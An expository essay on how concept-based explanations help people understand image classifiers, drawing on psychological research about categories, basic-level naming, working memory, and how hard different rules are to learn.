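# How concepts help people understand machine learning models, and what research on human concept learning says about it

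## What a concept is, in a mind and in a model

A machine learning classifier is a program that learns from examples how to sort inputs into classes, without a programmer writing down the rules. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "zebra" and the user wants to know why. Researchers in interpretability, or explainable AI, try to answer such questions, and they could give her several different answers.

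She could get a list of weights, one for each pixel (the small coloured dots that make up the photograph). A pixel's weight is the rate at which the classifier's score for "zebra" changes as that pixel changes. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), which also uses the zebra as an example, writes the weight of the pixel at position (a, b) as the derivative ∂h_k(x)/∂x_(a,b), where x is the photograph and h_k(x) is the score for class k. A photograph of 300 by 300 pixels has 90,000 such weights, or more if its colours are counted separately. She could instead get a saliency map, which shows the same weights as a picture in which the pixels with the largest weights are brightest. The map might show a bright patch over the animal's flank. Or she could get a short statement that stripes mattered.

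The statement about stripes is the easiest of these to understand, and much interpretability research starts from that fact. But an easily understood statement can be wrong about the model, or correct and still not help her predict what the model will do with the next photograph.

### The basic terms

The photograph is an *instance*, a single thing that a person or a model has to classify. A *feature* is a property of an instance. Having stripes is a feature of the animal in the picture, but the classifier receives only pixel values, which are its raw features. A *category* is a set of instances that people treat as alike, such as all zebras. A *concept* is a person's mental representation of a category, used to recognise its members and draw inferences about them. Someone with the concept of a zebra expects the animal to eat grass and run from lions, although the photograph shows neither.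 A *label* is the name that goes with an instance, here the word "zebra", which a child can say at the right picture without knowing anything else about zebras. The label may have been attached to a training photograph by a person or returned by the classifier.

A *trained model* is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure has tuned on labelled instances until the outputs mostly match the labels. A neural network works in layers, computing one list of numbers from the pixel values, a second list from the first, and so on until it reaches a score for each class. The numbers in between are the network's *activations*. An *explanation* is an account, meant for a person, of why the model gave its output. The pixel weights, the saliency map and the statement about stripes are all explanations, good or bad, and the statement about stripes is a *concept-based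 explanation*.

### Two things that go by the name "concept"

In psychology and philosophy, a concept is something a thinker has. Shea's encyclopedia entry *Concepts* (2024) reserves the word for a mental representation that refers to things in the world and that the thinker can recombine with others in deliberate thought. Someone who has the concepts of a zebra and of stripes can think about a zebra without stripes even if she has never seen one. Shea distinguishes the concept from the thinker's *conceptions*, the stored information she draws on when she uses it: what zebras are typically like, particular zebras she remembers, and what she believes makes an animal a zebra. Psychological theories of concepts disagree mostly about this stored information.

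For Shea, some representations that sort things into categories are not concepts either. English speakers hear /r/ and /l/ as different sounds, but hearing the difference does not require a representation that they could use in deliberate thinking. On this account, a system can sort its inputs reliably and still have no concept of what it sorts. This matters for machine learning because researchers looking for concepts in a network mostly test for reliable sorting.

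Machine learning researchers define "concept" in different ways. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, collect several definitions from the literature, including any notion that natural language can describe and any meaningful region of an image. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a more formal definition, a mapping from inputs to a fixed set of classes. In the puzzle game Sokoban, for example, one concept maps each board to the number of targets still empty. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, say that a precise definition "is not easy", but work with clusters of image segments that produce similar activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the broadest definition, a distinct, reusable unit of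 information that can be identified across different contexts, even if it has no natural description in human terms. They also point out that the field uses "concept" and "feature" inconsistently.

Under these definitions, "striped" can be roughly three things. It can be a labelled attribute, a yes or no that someone has recorded for each photograph. It can be a direction in a layer's activations. If the layer has m activations, each photograph is a point in an m-dimensional space, and striped photographs may lie further along some line through that space than other photographs do. Or it can be a cluster, a set of image patches whose points lie close together. A direction or a cluster in the activations is a *model concept*. None of the three is a mental representation, and whether a model concept matches anything in a person's head is an open question in each case.

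Kim and colleagues describe the state of a model as a point in one vector space, E_m, and place human concepts in another, E_h. An interpretation is a function g from E_m to E_h. They acknowledge that g may miss some of what is in the model and cannot cover every human concept. Nobody has access to E_h, whose contents they call "unknown", so in practice a set of example photographs stands in for the human concept. This is a reasonable shortcut, but it means the method compares the model's activations with somebody's selection of pictures.

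Their paper contains an example of what can go wrong. They took photographs labelled "CEO" from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and found the direction that separates the activations of these photographs from those of others, which they call a concept activation vector. Then they ranked pictures of stripes by how closely each lined up with the "CEO" direction. The top three were pinstripes, which they connect with the suits and ties that chief executives may wear.

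A person who learns that the CEO concept raised a network's score does not thereby know what the network responded to, because "concept" means different things for the person and the network. Her concept is a mental representation that lets her infer that someone runs a company, and it still applies if he wears a T-shirt. The network's concept is a direction, given by a flat boundary between the activations of some photographs and those of others. That direction responds at least in part to pinstriped cloth, though three pictures are limited evidence and it may well respond to other things. If she assumes the two concepts match, she is likely to guess wrong about how the network responds to a chief executive in a T-shirt or a bank clerk in a good suit.

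The existence of a direction is weak evidence. Kim and colleagues point out that a random set of photographs also yields one, so they repeat the procedure many times and keep only directions that give consistent results. Names also call for caution. Researchers at OpenAI found a single activation that correlated fairly well with the sentiment of a text and called it the "sentiment neuron". In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) recommend writing sentiment here with a subscript M, for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

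### Understanding a model and supervising it

"Understanding" a model can mean being able to predict its outputs on new instances, knowing what it relies on, or foreseeing where it will go wrong. A person can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, someone who knows nothing about a good classifier can predict its output on most ordinary photographs by looking at each photograph and assuming that the classifier is right. For this reason, experiments on *simulatability*, which is how accurately a person can predict a model's output, usually compare people who have an explanation with people who do not.

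Knowing what a model relies on can help a person anticipate failures that its past successes don't reveal. Ghorbani and colleagues found that in Inception-V3, a widely used image classifier, players' jerseys mattered more than the ball for basketball photographs. Jerseys appeared in 48 of the 50 training photographs they checked. Someone who knows this has reason to expect trouble with a photograph of a ball on an empty driveway, even if the model has done well on ordinary photographs. Barez and colleagues make the more general point that two models can give identical outputs while one relies on sound features and the other on shortcuts that fail when conditions change.

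*Supervising* a model means labelling instances for it to learn from, checking its outputs, and correcting it. The correction may be a new label or new training data. In some models, a person can also change an intermediate value. For example, if the model has scored a plain brown horse as "striped", a person can change that score and have the model recompute its answer. Supervision and understanding help each other, but neither guarantees the other. People can correct wrong labels without knowing what causes them. Barez and colleagues warn that identifying an internal mechanism and confirming its causal role does not automatically let researchers control the behaviour it produces.

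### The argument for explaining models in concepts

Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) briefly make the case for concept-based explanation in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, a review of such methods. They suggest that weights on individual pixels may not communicate a model's reasons "at the right level of abstraction". They write that human reasoning often involves "concept-based thinking", which they relate loosely to groupings of similar examples, so explanations in terms of concepts may serve people better. For the claim about human reasoning, they cite four works (a 1983 article by Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman, Joshua Tenenbaum's doctoral thesis, a reader edited by Margolis and Laurence, and an essay by Eleanor Rosch) but do not discuss their findings.

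The passage is only a few sentences long. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. People think by grouping similar instances.
2. Descriptions in raw features or weights do not present such groups.
3. A model's computation can be described in groups that people share.
4. Given that description, people predict and correct the model better.

Any one of these four claims can be false while the other three are true, and each needs a different kind of evidence. An experiment on how people learn categories is not evidence about what is inside a network, and finding a direction in a network's activations doesn't show whether people can use it.

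Grouping things may be only part of how people understand them. According to Shea, psychologists now largely accept that at different times people draw on typical properties, remembered cases and beliefs about causes. Someone who knows that a virus causes the runny nose in flu knows more than which patients have runny noses. If people want this kind of understanding of a classifier, then "stripes mattered" is an incomplete explanation, because it leaves out how the classifier combines the stripes with the animal's shape and the grass behind it.

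Whether raw features hide the groups that people use depends on the data. A model that predicts illness from a patient record may take age, blood pressure and smoking as inputs. Doctors already think in these terms, so the weights on them might be all the explanation a doctor needs. The raw features of photographs seem much more likely to hide the groups people use. A saliency map covers only one picture, and Kim and colleagues ask what a person could conclude from the maps of two cat photographs if the ears were brighter in one than in the other. The person could not tell how much ears matter to "cat" in general. Barez and colleagues repeat a separate complaint, that some saliency methods produce maps that are insensitive to the model's own parameters. This is a serious fault, but it concerns accuracy and doesn't support the claim about levels of description, because an inaccurate explanation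 in concepts would be no better.

The claim that a model's computation can be described in shared groups is the most disputed of the four. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) lists the belief that deep networks learn human concepts among the field's misconceptions, partly because shortcuts are enough for simple classifications. Hewitt and colleagues start from the premise that people and machines conceptualise the world differently, and disagree with those who expect this difference to disappear as models grow. Lee and colleagues write that a model, to be understandable, "must operate using the same conceptual 'alphabet' as humans", and that ideally it would. But the argument requires that models actually do this, not just that it would be desirable. A result from Ghorbani and colleagues shows how much the groupings can differ. They took the image patches that mattered most for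 a class and scattered them at random over a blank background. For 20 of the 100 classes they examined, including zebras, the network still gave the right label to more than 80% of these images, although a person looking at the zebra images would see scraps of hide.

A description can also use shared groups and still leave out too much. Yeh and colleagues give an artificial case in which the input is a row of m fair coin flips and the model's output depends on whether the number of heads is odd. Each flip is a concept anyone can understand, but a person who knows all but one of them can still only guess the output. Their completeness score, which is the share of the model's accuracy above chance that can be recovered from the concepts alone, therefore drops from 1 to 0 when a single concept is missing. Few real classifiers are likely to depend so heavily on every concept, but a true description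 such as "stripes mattered" could still leave a person predicting the output little better than chance.

Finally, people may be unable to use a description even when it is accurate and complete. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) finds that one existing method uses 112 concepts, another uses 660 and two more use 1,197, while its studies with people put the upper bound on how many they can use at 32. A list of 1,197 concept scores for the zebra photograph is much shorter than a list of 90,000 pixel weights, but hardly anyone would work through either.

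## What grouping does for memory, inference and communication

The argument for explaining models in concepts assumes that people think by grouping similar instances, which few psychologists would dispute. Psychologists have put more work into finding out what people gain from grouping, and their findings are relevant to models because a concept-based explanation should give its readers the same benefits. For example, if people group things to save effort, an explanation should use the groups that save more effort.

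### Economy and the basic level

*Principles of Categorization* (Rosch, 1978) opens with Borges's description of an encyclopedia that divided animals into those belonging to the Emperor, stray dogs, animals that had just broken a vase, and so on. Rosch uses the list because no culture sorts animals this way. Someone who learns that an animal is a bird can expect wings, feathers and a beak, but would know almost nothing else about an animal after learning that it had just broken a vase.

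Rosch explains the difference with two principles. The first, *cognitive economy*, is that a system of categories should give the most information for the least mental effort. The second is that the attributes people perceive in objects come in bundles. Wings occur with feathers much more often than with fur, so a category that follows this bundle gives a lot of information for little effort. Rosch stresses that these are bundles in the world as people perceive it, and that a dog, with its sharper sense of smell, must perceive a different structure. The same presumably goes for a network that receives only pixel values, so the most economical groupings for the network may not be the most economical ones for people.

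Narrow categories support more predictions than broad ones, since dalmatians have more in common with each other than dogs in general do. But a person who used only narrow categories would have to keep track of many more of them, and would notice differences that mostly don't matter to her. The *basic level* is a compromise. It is the most inclusive level at which the members of a category still share many attributes. "Dog" is at the basic level, "animal" is above it (superordinate) and "dalmatian" is below it (subordinate).

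In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) tried to define the basic level mathematically. The validity of a cue x for a category y is the conditional probability P(y|x), for example the probability that something is a chair given that it has a seat. They add up these validities over all of a category's attributes and expect the total to be highest at the basic level. "Furniture" should score low because pieces of furniture share few attributes, and "kitchen chair" should score low because most of its attributes also belong to other chairs. The total is an awkward quantity, as they acknowledge in a footnote. It isn't a probability, and if it were, the most inclusive category would always have the highest score, because an object is always at least as likely to be an animal as to be a dog.

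Corter and Gluck (1992) start instead from the hypothesis that a category is useful to the extent that it improves predictions about its members. In its simplest form, their measure of the utility of a category c is

P(c) × Σ [P(f|c)² − P(f)²],

where P(c) is the share of instances that belong to c and the sum runs over the features f. The term in brackets is the gain in correct guesses about a feature from knowing that an instance belongs to c, for someone who guesses each feature as often as it occurs.

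Suppose a household has four birds and four dogs, and two of the dogs are dalmatians. All the dogs bark and have fur, the birds do neither, and only the dalmatians have spots. "Dog" then has a utility of 0.84, "dalmatian" 0.61 and "animal" 0. Knowing that an animal is a dalmatian allows better predictions about it than knowing that it is a dog, but "dalmatian" scores lower because it covers fewer of the animals. Corter and Gluck report that their measure predicted the basic level for natural categories and for artificial ones from learning experiments.

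The experiments of Rosch and colleagues do not depend on either formula. The researchers asked 200 students to list attributes for 90 names from nine taxonomies, which are systems of nested categories such as furniture, chair and kitchen chair. Each name went to 20 students, who had 90 seconds to respond, and an attribute counted only if at least six of them listed it. After seven judges corrected the lists, furniture had no common attributes, while chairs, tables and lamps had 7 on average, and narrower types such as kitchen chairs had 7.8. For clothing, the three figures were 2, 8.3 and 9.7. Most of the gain came between the superordinate and basic levels, although the average for vehicles also rose considerably in the next step, from 11.7 to 16.8.

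Trees, fish and birds did not fit the prediction. The team had expected categories like "eagle" and "trout" to be basic, but "bird" already had 14 common attributes, and eagles, sparrows and cardinals averaged only 16, so "bird" was the basic level for these students. Rosch later attributed this to their lack of knowledge. An ichthyologist might have listed enough attributes for trout and salmon to make those the basic level, a possibility the 1976 paper raises but does not test.

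People also seem to recognise things first at the basic level. In another experiment, students heard a name, saw a photograph half a second later, and pressed a key to show whether the name was right. When it was, they took 535 milliseconds on average for basic-level names, 591 for superordinate names and 659 for subordinate ones. Young children can sort things at the basic level before they can sort them into broader groups. Three-year-olds were shown three pictures and asked to pick the two that were the same kind of thing, which they would get right 33% of the time by guessing. They were right 99% of the time for pairs such as two cats, but only 55% of the time for pairs such as a car and a train.

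An explanation of a model's output should therefore be easiest to understand when it uses basic-level terms. Some evidence suggests that more general terms would also be less useful. Rosch and colleagues asked students to judge whether two photographs were identical. Hearing a basic-level name such as "chair" beforehand reduced the time for correct "same" answers from 601 to 554 milliseconds. Subordinate names helped about as much, but superordinate names such as "furniture" did not help. If "furniture" doesn't help people prepare for a picture of a chair, it probably won't help them much in working out which features of a chair a network responds to.

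But the easiest level may be the wrong one for a particular model. If the birds leave the household above, the utility of "dog" falls to 0, because every remaining animal is a dog, and "dalmatian" becomes the most useful category. Similarly, "dog" can't explain the predictions of a classifier that only distinguishes dog breeds, so an explanation has to use more specific features, such as spots and ear shape. The right level may also depend on the reader, if experts do have a lower basic level than other people.

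Rosch's principles explain the categories that exist in a culture and its language. She does not offer them as a model of how a person assigns things to categories, so they are better evidence about which words to use in an explanation than about how a person will reason with those words.

### Predicting features that nobody has seen

Knowing an instance's category lets a person predict things about it that they have not observed. Gelman and Markman (1986), in *Categories and induction in young children*, tested whether four-year-olds base such predictions on an instance's category or on its appearance. In one of their 20 sets of pictures, a child saw a tropical fish, a dolphin, and a shark that looked more like the dolphin than like the tropical fish. The experimenter called the tropical fish and the shark "fish" and the dolphin "dolphin". She said that the tropical fish stays underwater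 to breathe and the dolphin pops above the water to breathe, then asked how the shark breathes.

The children gave the answer that went with the category 68% of the time. Other children, who saw only the third picture and heard nothing about the first two, were right 53% of the time, which is close to guessing, so prior knowledge alone does not explain the result. Appearance still had some influence, because children chose the category answer 88% of the time when the label and the appearance both suggested it. Undergraduates who answered harder questions about similar pictures went with the category 86% of the time.

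Children did not need to hear the same word twice to follow the category. In a later experiment, Gelman and Markman used pairs such as "rabbit" and "bunny", and children still followed the category 63% of the time. But children did not extend every property to the whole category. When the questions were about properties such as weight, which depend more on an animal's size than on its kind, the share of answers that followed the category fell to 49%. Of the 20 children asked these questions, four consistently went by appearance, four consistently went by category, and the other 12 did neither.

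Psychologists disagree about why labels have this influence. Morgan and Johansen (2020), in *Comparing methods of category learning*, review experiments by Takashi Yamauchi and Arthur Markman in which people predicted the missing features of made-up objects. People relied more on an object's label than on its similarity to other objects, and Yamauchi and Markman concluded that labels have a special status. Johansen and other colleagues repeated the result but suggested a simpler explanation, that the label was the most noticeable thing on the screen.

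Morgan and Johansen themselves studied how people learn categories. In *classification learning*, a person assigns an instance to a category and then finds out whether she was right. For example, she calls a small furry animal a cat and someone corrects her. In *feature-inference learning*, she already knows the animal is a cat and predicts a feature, such as whether it will purr or bite when stroked. Yamauchi and Markman had proposed that classification mostly teaches people what separates categories, while feature inference teaches them what is typical of each one.

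In Morgan and Johansen's first experiment, 120 students learned about two types of rocket ship, "dretons" and "rilbars", which varied in their wings, stripes and boosters. Half of the students supplied the name, and the other half saw the name and supplied a feature. Across the study, people in both conditions mostly reported using rules, and those rules largely matched their answers. The students who saw the names tended to build their rules around them. The results suggest that a visible label changes what people attend to, but they did not support the idea that the two tasks produce different kinds of representation.

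Someone who guesses a classifier's output on a series of photographs, and is told after each guess whether she was right, is doing classification learning. If Yamauchi and Markman are right, she could become good at predicting which photographs will get the label "zebra" and still know little about what those photographs have in common for the network.

A named explanation carries a different risk, which is that people may infer too much from the name. A person who hears that a network detected "fish" will probably expect it to treat a shark much as it treats a goldfish, just as the children expected a shark to breathe like a tropical fish. The children's inference works because real fish share much of their biology, including features no one can see. A direction in a network's activations may not reflect any comparable shared structure, as the pinstripes near the "CEO" direction suggested.

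### Fitting more into working memory

Grouping saves space in both long-term and working memory. In the textbook chapter *Concepts: Structure and Acquisition*, Levering and Kurtz explain that remembering every apple as a distinct thing would take a lot of effort and long-term memory capacity, so people organise their experiences of apples under one concept. Grouping also saves space in working memory, which holds the small amount of material a person can keep in mind at one moment.

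After hearing a list once, people can usually repeat about seven unrelated items. George Miller reviewed the evidence on this limit in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). The number changes little between digits and words, although a word carries far more information than a digit. Miller concluded that the limit applies to *chunks*, familiar units that a person treats as single items. He described how the psychologist Sidney Smith trained himself to group strings of 0s and 1s and rename each group as a single digit, so that 110 001 011 became 6 1 3. Smith could then repeat about 40 binary digits.

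William Chase and Herbert Simon reported a similar result for chess players in *Perception in Chess* (1973). They gave a master, a good amateur and a beginner five seconds to look at each of several positions from real games, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, and the beginner about four. When Chase and Simon arranged the pieces at random, the master lost his advantage. They concluded that he had been remembering familiar clusters of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and that each cluster took up only one place in memory.

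In *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001), Nelson Cowan argued that the limit is about four chunks rather than seven, based on his review of experiments that kept people from rehearsing the items or combining them into larger units.

A chunk groups things that appear together, such as a king and its pawns on one board, while a category groups things that resemble each other, such as apples, even if a person sees them years apart. The chess study is therefore only indirect evidence that people think by grouping similar instances. It is relevant because a player can see a castled king as one unit only if he has seen similar arrangements before.

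This work suggests using few concepts to explain a model, perhaps about four if the reader has to consider them all at once. A longer written list can still be useful because the reader can look back at it, and experiments that test the limit with model explanations are better evidence than experiments on memory for digits. The work also suggests using familiar concepts. "Striped" takes up one place in memory for anyone who knows the word. A model concept that matches no human concept would need a description, such as "thin light lines on dark cloth, but only near a collar", and would take up several places until the reader learned to treat it as one thing.

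### Whether names help people learn

A name lets one person refer to a category without showing another person examples of it. In *Language Is Not Just for Talking* (2007), Gary Lupyan, David Rakison and James McClelland tested whether a name also helps people learn the category. Adults saw pictures of aliens, decided whether to approach or avoid each one, and found out whether they had chosen correctly. Some also received a made-up name for each kind of alien. The names were redundant, as Kaicher (2025) points out in *Replication of 'Language is not Just for Talking'*, because they gave no further information about which alien belonged to which kind. Even so, the people who received names learned the categories faster than those who received either no names or a nonlinguistic cue.

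In *Are Redundant Labels Helpful during Category Learning?*, Kaicher, Markman and Gwilliams (2026) repeated one of the 2007 study's experiments with adults online and did not find that participants given labels learned faster. FORRT, which keeps an atlas of replications, lists no other attempt on its page for the 2007 study. This failed replication is a good reason not to rely on the original finding, though it does not show that the finding was false.

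*Linguistic Overhypotheses in Category Learning* describes a computational model of a learner who expects labelled categories to have a certain structure. A label speeds up this learner when the category has that structure and slows it down when it doesn't. If people learn this way, giving a familiar kind of name to a machine learning model's concept that lacks the expected structure could be worse than showing the example pictures without a name.

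None of this directly tests the names that concept-based explanations use. The words for the aliens were made up, so people had no prior knowledge of what they meant. Readers already know what "striped" means, so they should understand an explanation that uses it without any learning, provided that the model concept matches the word. The case for naming model concepts therefore depends much more on whether the names are accurate than on the experiment with the aliens.

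People are also likely to choose coarse names. Rosch and colleagues asked students to write the name of the object under each photograph in a series, and about 99% of the roughly 1,600 answers were basic-level names. The result held even when a packet contained two types of the same thing, such as a sports car and a four-door sedan, which "car" did not distinguish. In a further test, students from the same population knew most of the more specific names. People who label training photographs, or who name clusters of image patches from a network, may well do the same unless asked to be more precise.

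### What a group hides

Treating different instances as the same means ignoring some of the differences between them. Lupyan's research summary, *Some Past and Present Projects*, describes an example from his 2008 study, *From Chair to "Chair"*, in which calling a chair "chair" made it harder for people to remember later whether they had seen that particular chair. This usually matters little, because people rarely need to remember individual chairs. Rosch's point about economy was that it helps to ignore differences that are irrelevant to the purpose at hand.

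A person who supervises a model has a different purpose, and may need to see the differences inside a group. Suppose a classifier judges 1,000 photographs of moles, 900 on light skin and 100 on dark skin. It gets 2% of the light-skin photographs wrong and 30% of the dark-skin ones. That makes 48 errors, so someone who thinks of all the photographs as "moles" sees an accuracy of about 95% and has little reason to look further.

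A concept-based explanation might not help her. "Irregular border" could correctly explain why the classifier flagged a mole in both sets, even if the classifier often misjudges borders on dark skin. To find the problem, she would have to compare the two sets, and she would first have to think of dividing the photographs by skin colour rather than, say, by camera or patient age.

Corter and Gluck's measure shows why people may be slow to separate moles on dark skin from the rest. It multiplies the gain in prediction by P(c), the share of instances in the category, which is only 0.1 for moles on dark skin. A small subgroup therefore tends to score low even when its members differ a lot from the rest. This weighting makes sense for someone who wants to know what to expect of most moles, but it works poorly for finding where a classifier fails.

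## Concepts as rules

Grouping helps people only if they can tell which instances belong in a group. On the *classical view* of concepts, they do this with a definition, a set of conditions that all members of the category meet and nothing else does. In Levering and Kurtz's example, a grandmother must be female and have grandchildren. Each condition is *necessary*, since nobody can be a grandmother without meeting it, and together they are *sufficient*, since anyone who meets both is a grandmother.

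Explaining a model would be easy if people's concepts were definitions and models also classified by definitions. The user who asked about the zebra photograph could learn a rule such as "striped and four-legged" and use it to predict the classifier's label for the next photograph. How well this works depends on which rules people can learn and apply, and on whether the categories they care about have definitions.

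### Testing hypotheses

Bruner, Goodnow and Austin, in *A Study of Thinking* (1956, reissued in 2017), treated learning a concept as a search for a rule. Their best-known materials were 81 cards that varied in the shape, colour and number of their figures and in their number of borders, with three values for each attribute. The experimenter chose a rule, such as "red circles", and showed the participant one card that fitted it. The participant then picked other cards one at a time, and the experimenter said whether each one fitted.

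Suppose the first card has two red circles and one border. If the rule is a combination of values, 15 rules are still possible, one for each way of choosing at least one of the card's four values. Bruner and his colleagues described four strategies for finding the right one. In *simultaneous scanning*, the participant keeps all the remaining rules in mind and eliminates some after every answer, which is efficient but requires remembering a lot. In *successive scanning*, she tests one guess, such as "red", until a card contradicts it, then tries another.

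*Conservative focusing* is easier than either. The participant keeps the first card as a reference and picks cards that differ from it in one value. If a card with two green circles and one border does not fit, the rule must include red. If it does fit, colour is irrelevant. Four such cards are enough to find the rule, and she has to remember only which values matter. In *focus gambling*, she changes several values at once. This is quicker when the new card still fits, but when it does not, she can't tell which change made the difference.

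A person can test an image classifier in the same way, by editing one property of a photograph and checking whether the label changes. But conservative focusing works only for rules that join their conditions with "and". Suppose the rule is "red or a circle" and the reference card shows red circles. Green circles still fit, so colour seems irrelevant, and red squares still fit, so shape seems irrelevant too. Likewise, if either stripes or savannah grass were enough for a network to label a photograph "zebra", someone who removed them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

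### Six ways to divide eight objects

In 1961 Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published a study of which rules are hard to learn. They used eight objects that differed in three features with two values each, for example shape (square or triangle), colour (black or white) and size (large or small). Nosofsky and Palmeri (1996), in *Learning to classify integral-dimension stimuli*, explain that there are 70 ways to put four of the eight objects in category A and the rest in category B, but only six types of problem. "Squares are in A" and "black objects are in A", for instance, are the same type because both depend on a single feature.

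| Type | An example of a rule for category A | Difficulty in 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| I | Squares | Easiest |
| II | Black squares and white triangles | Second easiest |
| III | Small squares and large black objects | About equal to IV and V |
| IV | Objects with at least two of the properties square, black and large | About equal to III and V |
| V | Squares, except that the small white square changes places with the small white triangle | About equal to III and IV |
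| VI | Objects with one or all three of the properties square, black and large | Hardest |

The rule for Type VI works like the coin flips described earlier, so someone who knows only two of an object's features has to guess its category. Morgan and Johansen describe another way to apply the rule, by remembering one object and comparing the others with it. An object that differs from it in one or all three features belongs to the opposite category, and one that differs in two belongs to the same category. Few people seem to find this rule, and the alternative is to memorise the objects.

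People learned Type II faster than Type V, although Type II should be harder if people simply generalise from similar objects. In Type II, neither shape nor colour is any use alone, because half of the squares and half of the black objects are in each category. A black square also has more close neighbours in the other category than in its own, since changing either its colour or its shape changes its category. In Type V, someone who looks only at shape classifies six of the eight objects correctly. Shepard and his colleagues suggested that people learn which features to attend to, and Type II lets them ignore size. A 1994 replication by Robert Nosofsky and colleagues found the same order of difficulty for all six types.

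Other experiments have produced a different order. Nosofsky and Palmeri gave the six problems to 288 undergraduates, 48 for each type, but used patches of colour that differed in hue, brightness and saturation. People can easily attend to an object's shape and ignore its colour, but they find it much harder to attend to a colour's brightness and ignore its saturation, because they see the colour as a whole. With these patches the order from easiest to hardest was I, IV, III, V, II, VI, although the difference between V and II was not statistically significant. Nosofsky and Palmeri caution that people learned all the problems more slowly than in the earlier studies, so something other than attention might have contributed to the change in order.

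Morgan and Johansen review two further studies. Bradley Love found Type IV easier than Type II when people learned the categories incidentally, without feedback. Kenneth Kurtz and colleagues found several ways to change how difficult Type II was relative to the other types, and questioned whether its usual place in the order of difficulty is universal. Morgan and Johansen conclude that only the easiest and hardest types hold their places fairly reliably. They add that the original shapes were especially suited to short verbal rules.

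People can fail to learn even these small problems. In Morgan and Johansen's first experiment, students went through the same eight rocket ships 40 times. Of the 15 who were trained on Type VI by predicting a feature, only two got more than 75% right over the last four rounds. A user who has to work out a classifier's rule from its outputs has a harder task, because she does not know in advance which features matter and will rarely see the same photograph twice.

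### Whether longer rules are harder

To explain the 1961 order of difficulty, Feldman's *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000) proposed that a concept's difficulty is proportional to its *Boolean complexity*, the length of the shortest logical formula that describes it.

To calculate the length, let s stand for square, b for black and l for large. A prime means "not", so s′ is a triangle. Letters side by side mean "and", and a plus sign means "or". The longest description of a category just lists its members. For Type I, the list is

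sbl + sbl′ + sb′l + sb′l′.

The first two objects are black squares of either size, so they reduce to sb. The other two reduce to sb′ in the same way. That leaves squares that are either black or white, which is just s. The list contained 12 letters, or *literals*, and the formula contains one, so Type I has a complexity of 1. For Type II, the list is

sbl + sbl′ + s′b′l + s′b′l′.

Size drops out again, which leaves sb + s′b′. This can't be shortened further, so the complexity is 4. The formula for Type VI hardly shrinks, and its shortest version is s(bl + b′l′) + s′(bl′ + b′l), with 10 literals. Feldman gave Types III, IV and V a complexity of 6 each, so his six values were in exactly the order of difficulty that Shepard and his colleagues had found.

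He then tested 41 types of concept with three or four features. Participants saw pictures of "amoebas" whose nuclei differed in shape, size, shading and number. The top half of a screen showed all the members of a made-up species, and the bottom half showed all the other amoebas. After a fixed time (10 seconds for species with two members, for example), participants saw the amoebas one by one and said which belonged to the species. They did worse as the concepts became more complex, and better when the species was the smaller of the two groups.

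Feldman used the effect of group size to reinterpret the older finding that people learn "and" rules more easily than "or" rules. "Black and square" and "black or square" both have a complexity of 2. But of the four combinations of colour and shape, "black and square" covers one and "black or square" covers three, so the difference in difficulty may come from group size rather than logic.

Complexity and group size together explained about half the variation in people's scores. That is a strong result for such a simple theory, but Feldman acknowledged that something else must also affect performance.

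Formula length also matches the difficulty of the six types less closely than it appears to. Finding the shortest formula is computationally hard, so Feldman used approximate methods, which missed shorter formulas for two of the types. The rule for Type III in the table, sl′ + bl, has four literals instead of six, and Type IV can be written as s(b + l) + bl, which has five. With these values, Type III should be as easy as Type II and easier than Type V, but in the 1961 experiment it was neither.

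A formula's length also depends on which logical connectives it can use. Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) describe this line of research as measuring a concept's complexity by writing it as a combination of simple perceptual features. Feldman combined the features with "and", "or" and "not". Adding "if and only if" (↔) shortens Type II to s ↔ b and Type VI to s ↔ b ↔ l, which has three literals. Any rule that depends on all three features needs at least three literals, so Type VI should then be no harder than Types III to V, yet people find it the hardest of all. Using Boolean complexity to explain difficulty therefore requires an independent reason to think that people reason with "and", "or" and "not" but not with "if and only if".

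The length of a formula also cannot explain Nosofsky and Palmeri's results with colour patches, because Type II has four literals whether its features are colour and shape or hue and brightness. Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called Feldman's result important but asked how far it would extend beyond Boolean concepts. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, partly answered this question. They measured the length of descriptions of other two-dimensional categories, including very irregular ones, and found that this length accounted well for how people learned them.

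The evidence supports a preference for short rules, but counting literals is too crude a way to rank two rules of similar length. The evidence also comes from people learning rules from examples, while someone who reads an explanation of a model gets the rule in writing, which can make a large difference. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a 2018 study by Stephen Muggleton and colleagues, who taught people a relational concept, which depends on how things are connected and not on their individual features. The participants could not reliably work out the concept from examples, but they could apply a definition that a computer program had learned.

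### Models written as rules

A *decision set* is a classifier made up of separate if-then rules, so a reader can look for the rule that fits and ignore the rest. In a *rule list*, a rule applies only if none of the rules above it did, and the reader has to keep track of the order. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2016 study by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec in which people described a model's behaviour faster and more accurately from decision sets than from rule lists. Researchers can train a decision set as the model itself or fit one to a neural network's outputs, in which case it only approximates the network.

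Readable models are useful because people can compare them with what they know. Lage and colleagues give the example of a classifier for pneumonia patients that had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. Its developers inspected it and found that doctors had treated patients with asthma more aggressively, so fewer of them had died. A doctor who saw a rule linking asthma to lower risk would probably notice the problem at once.

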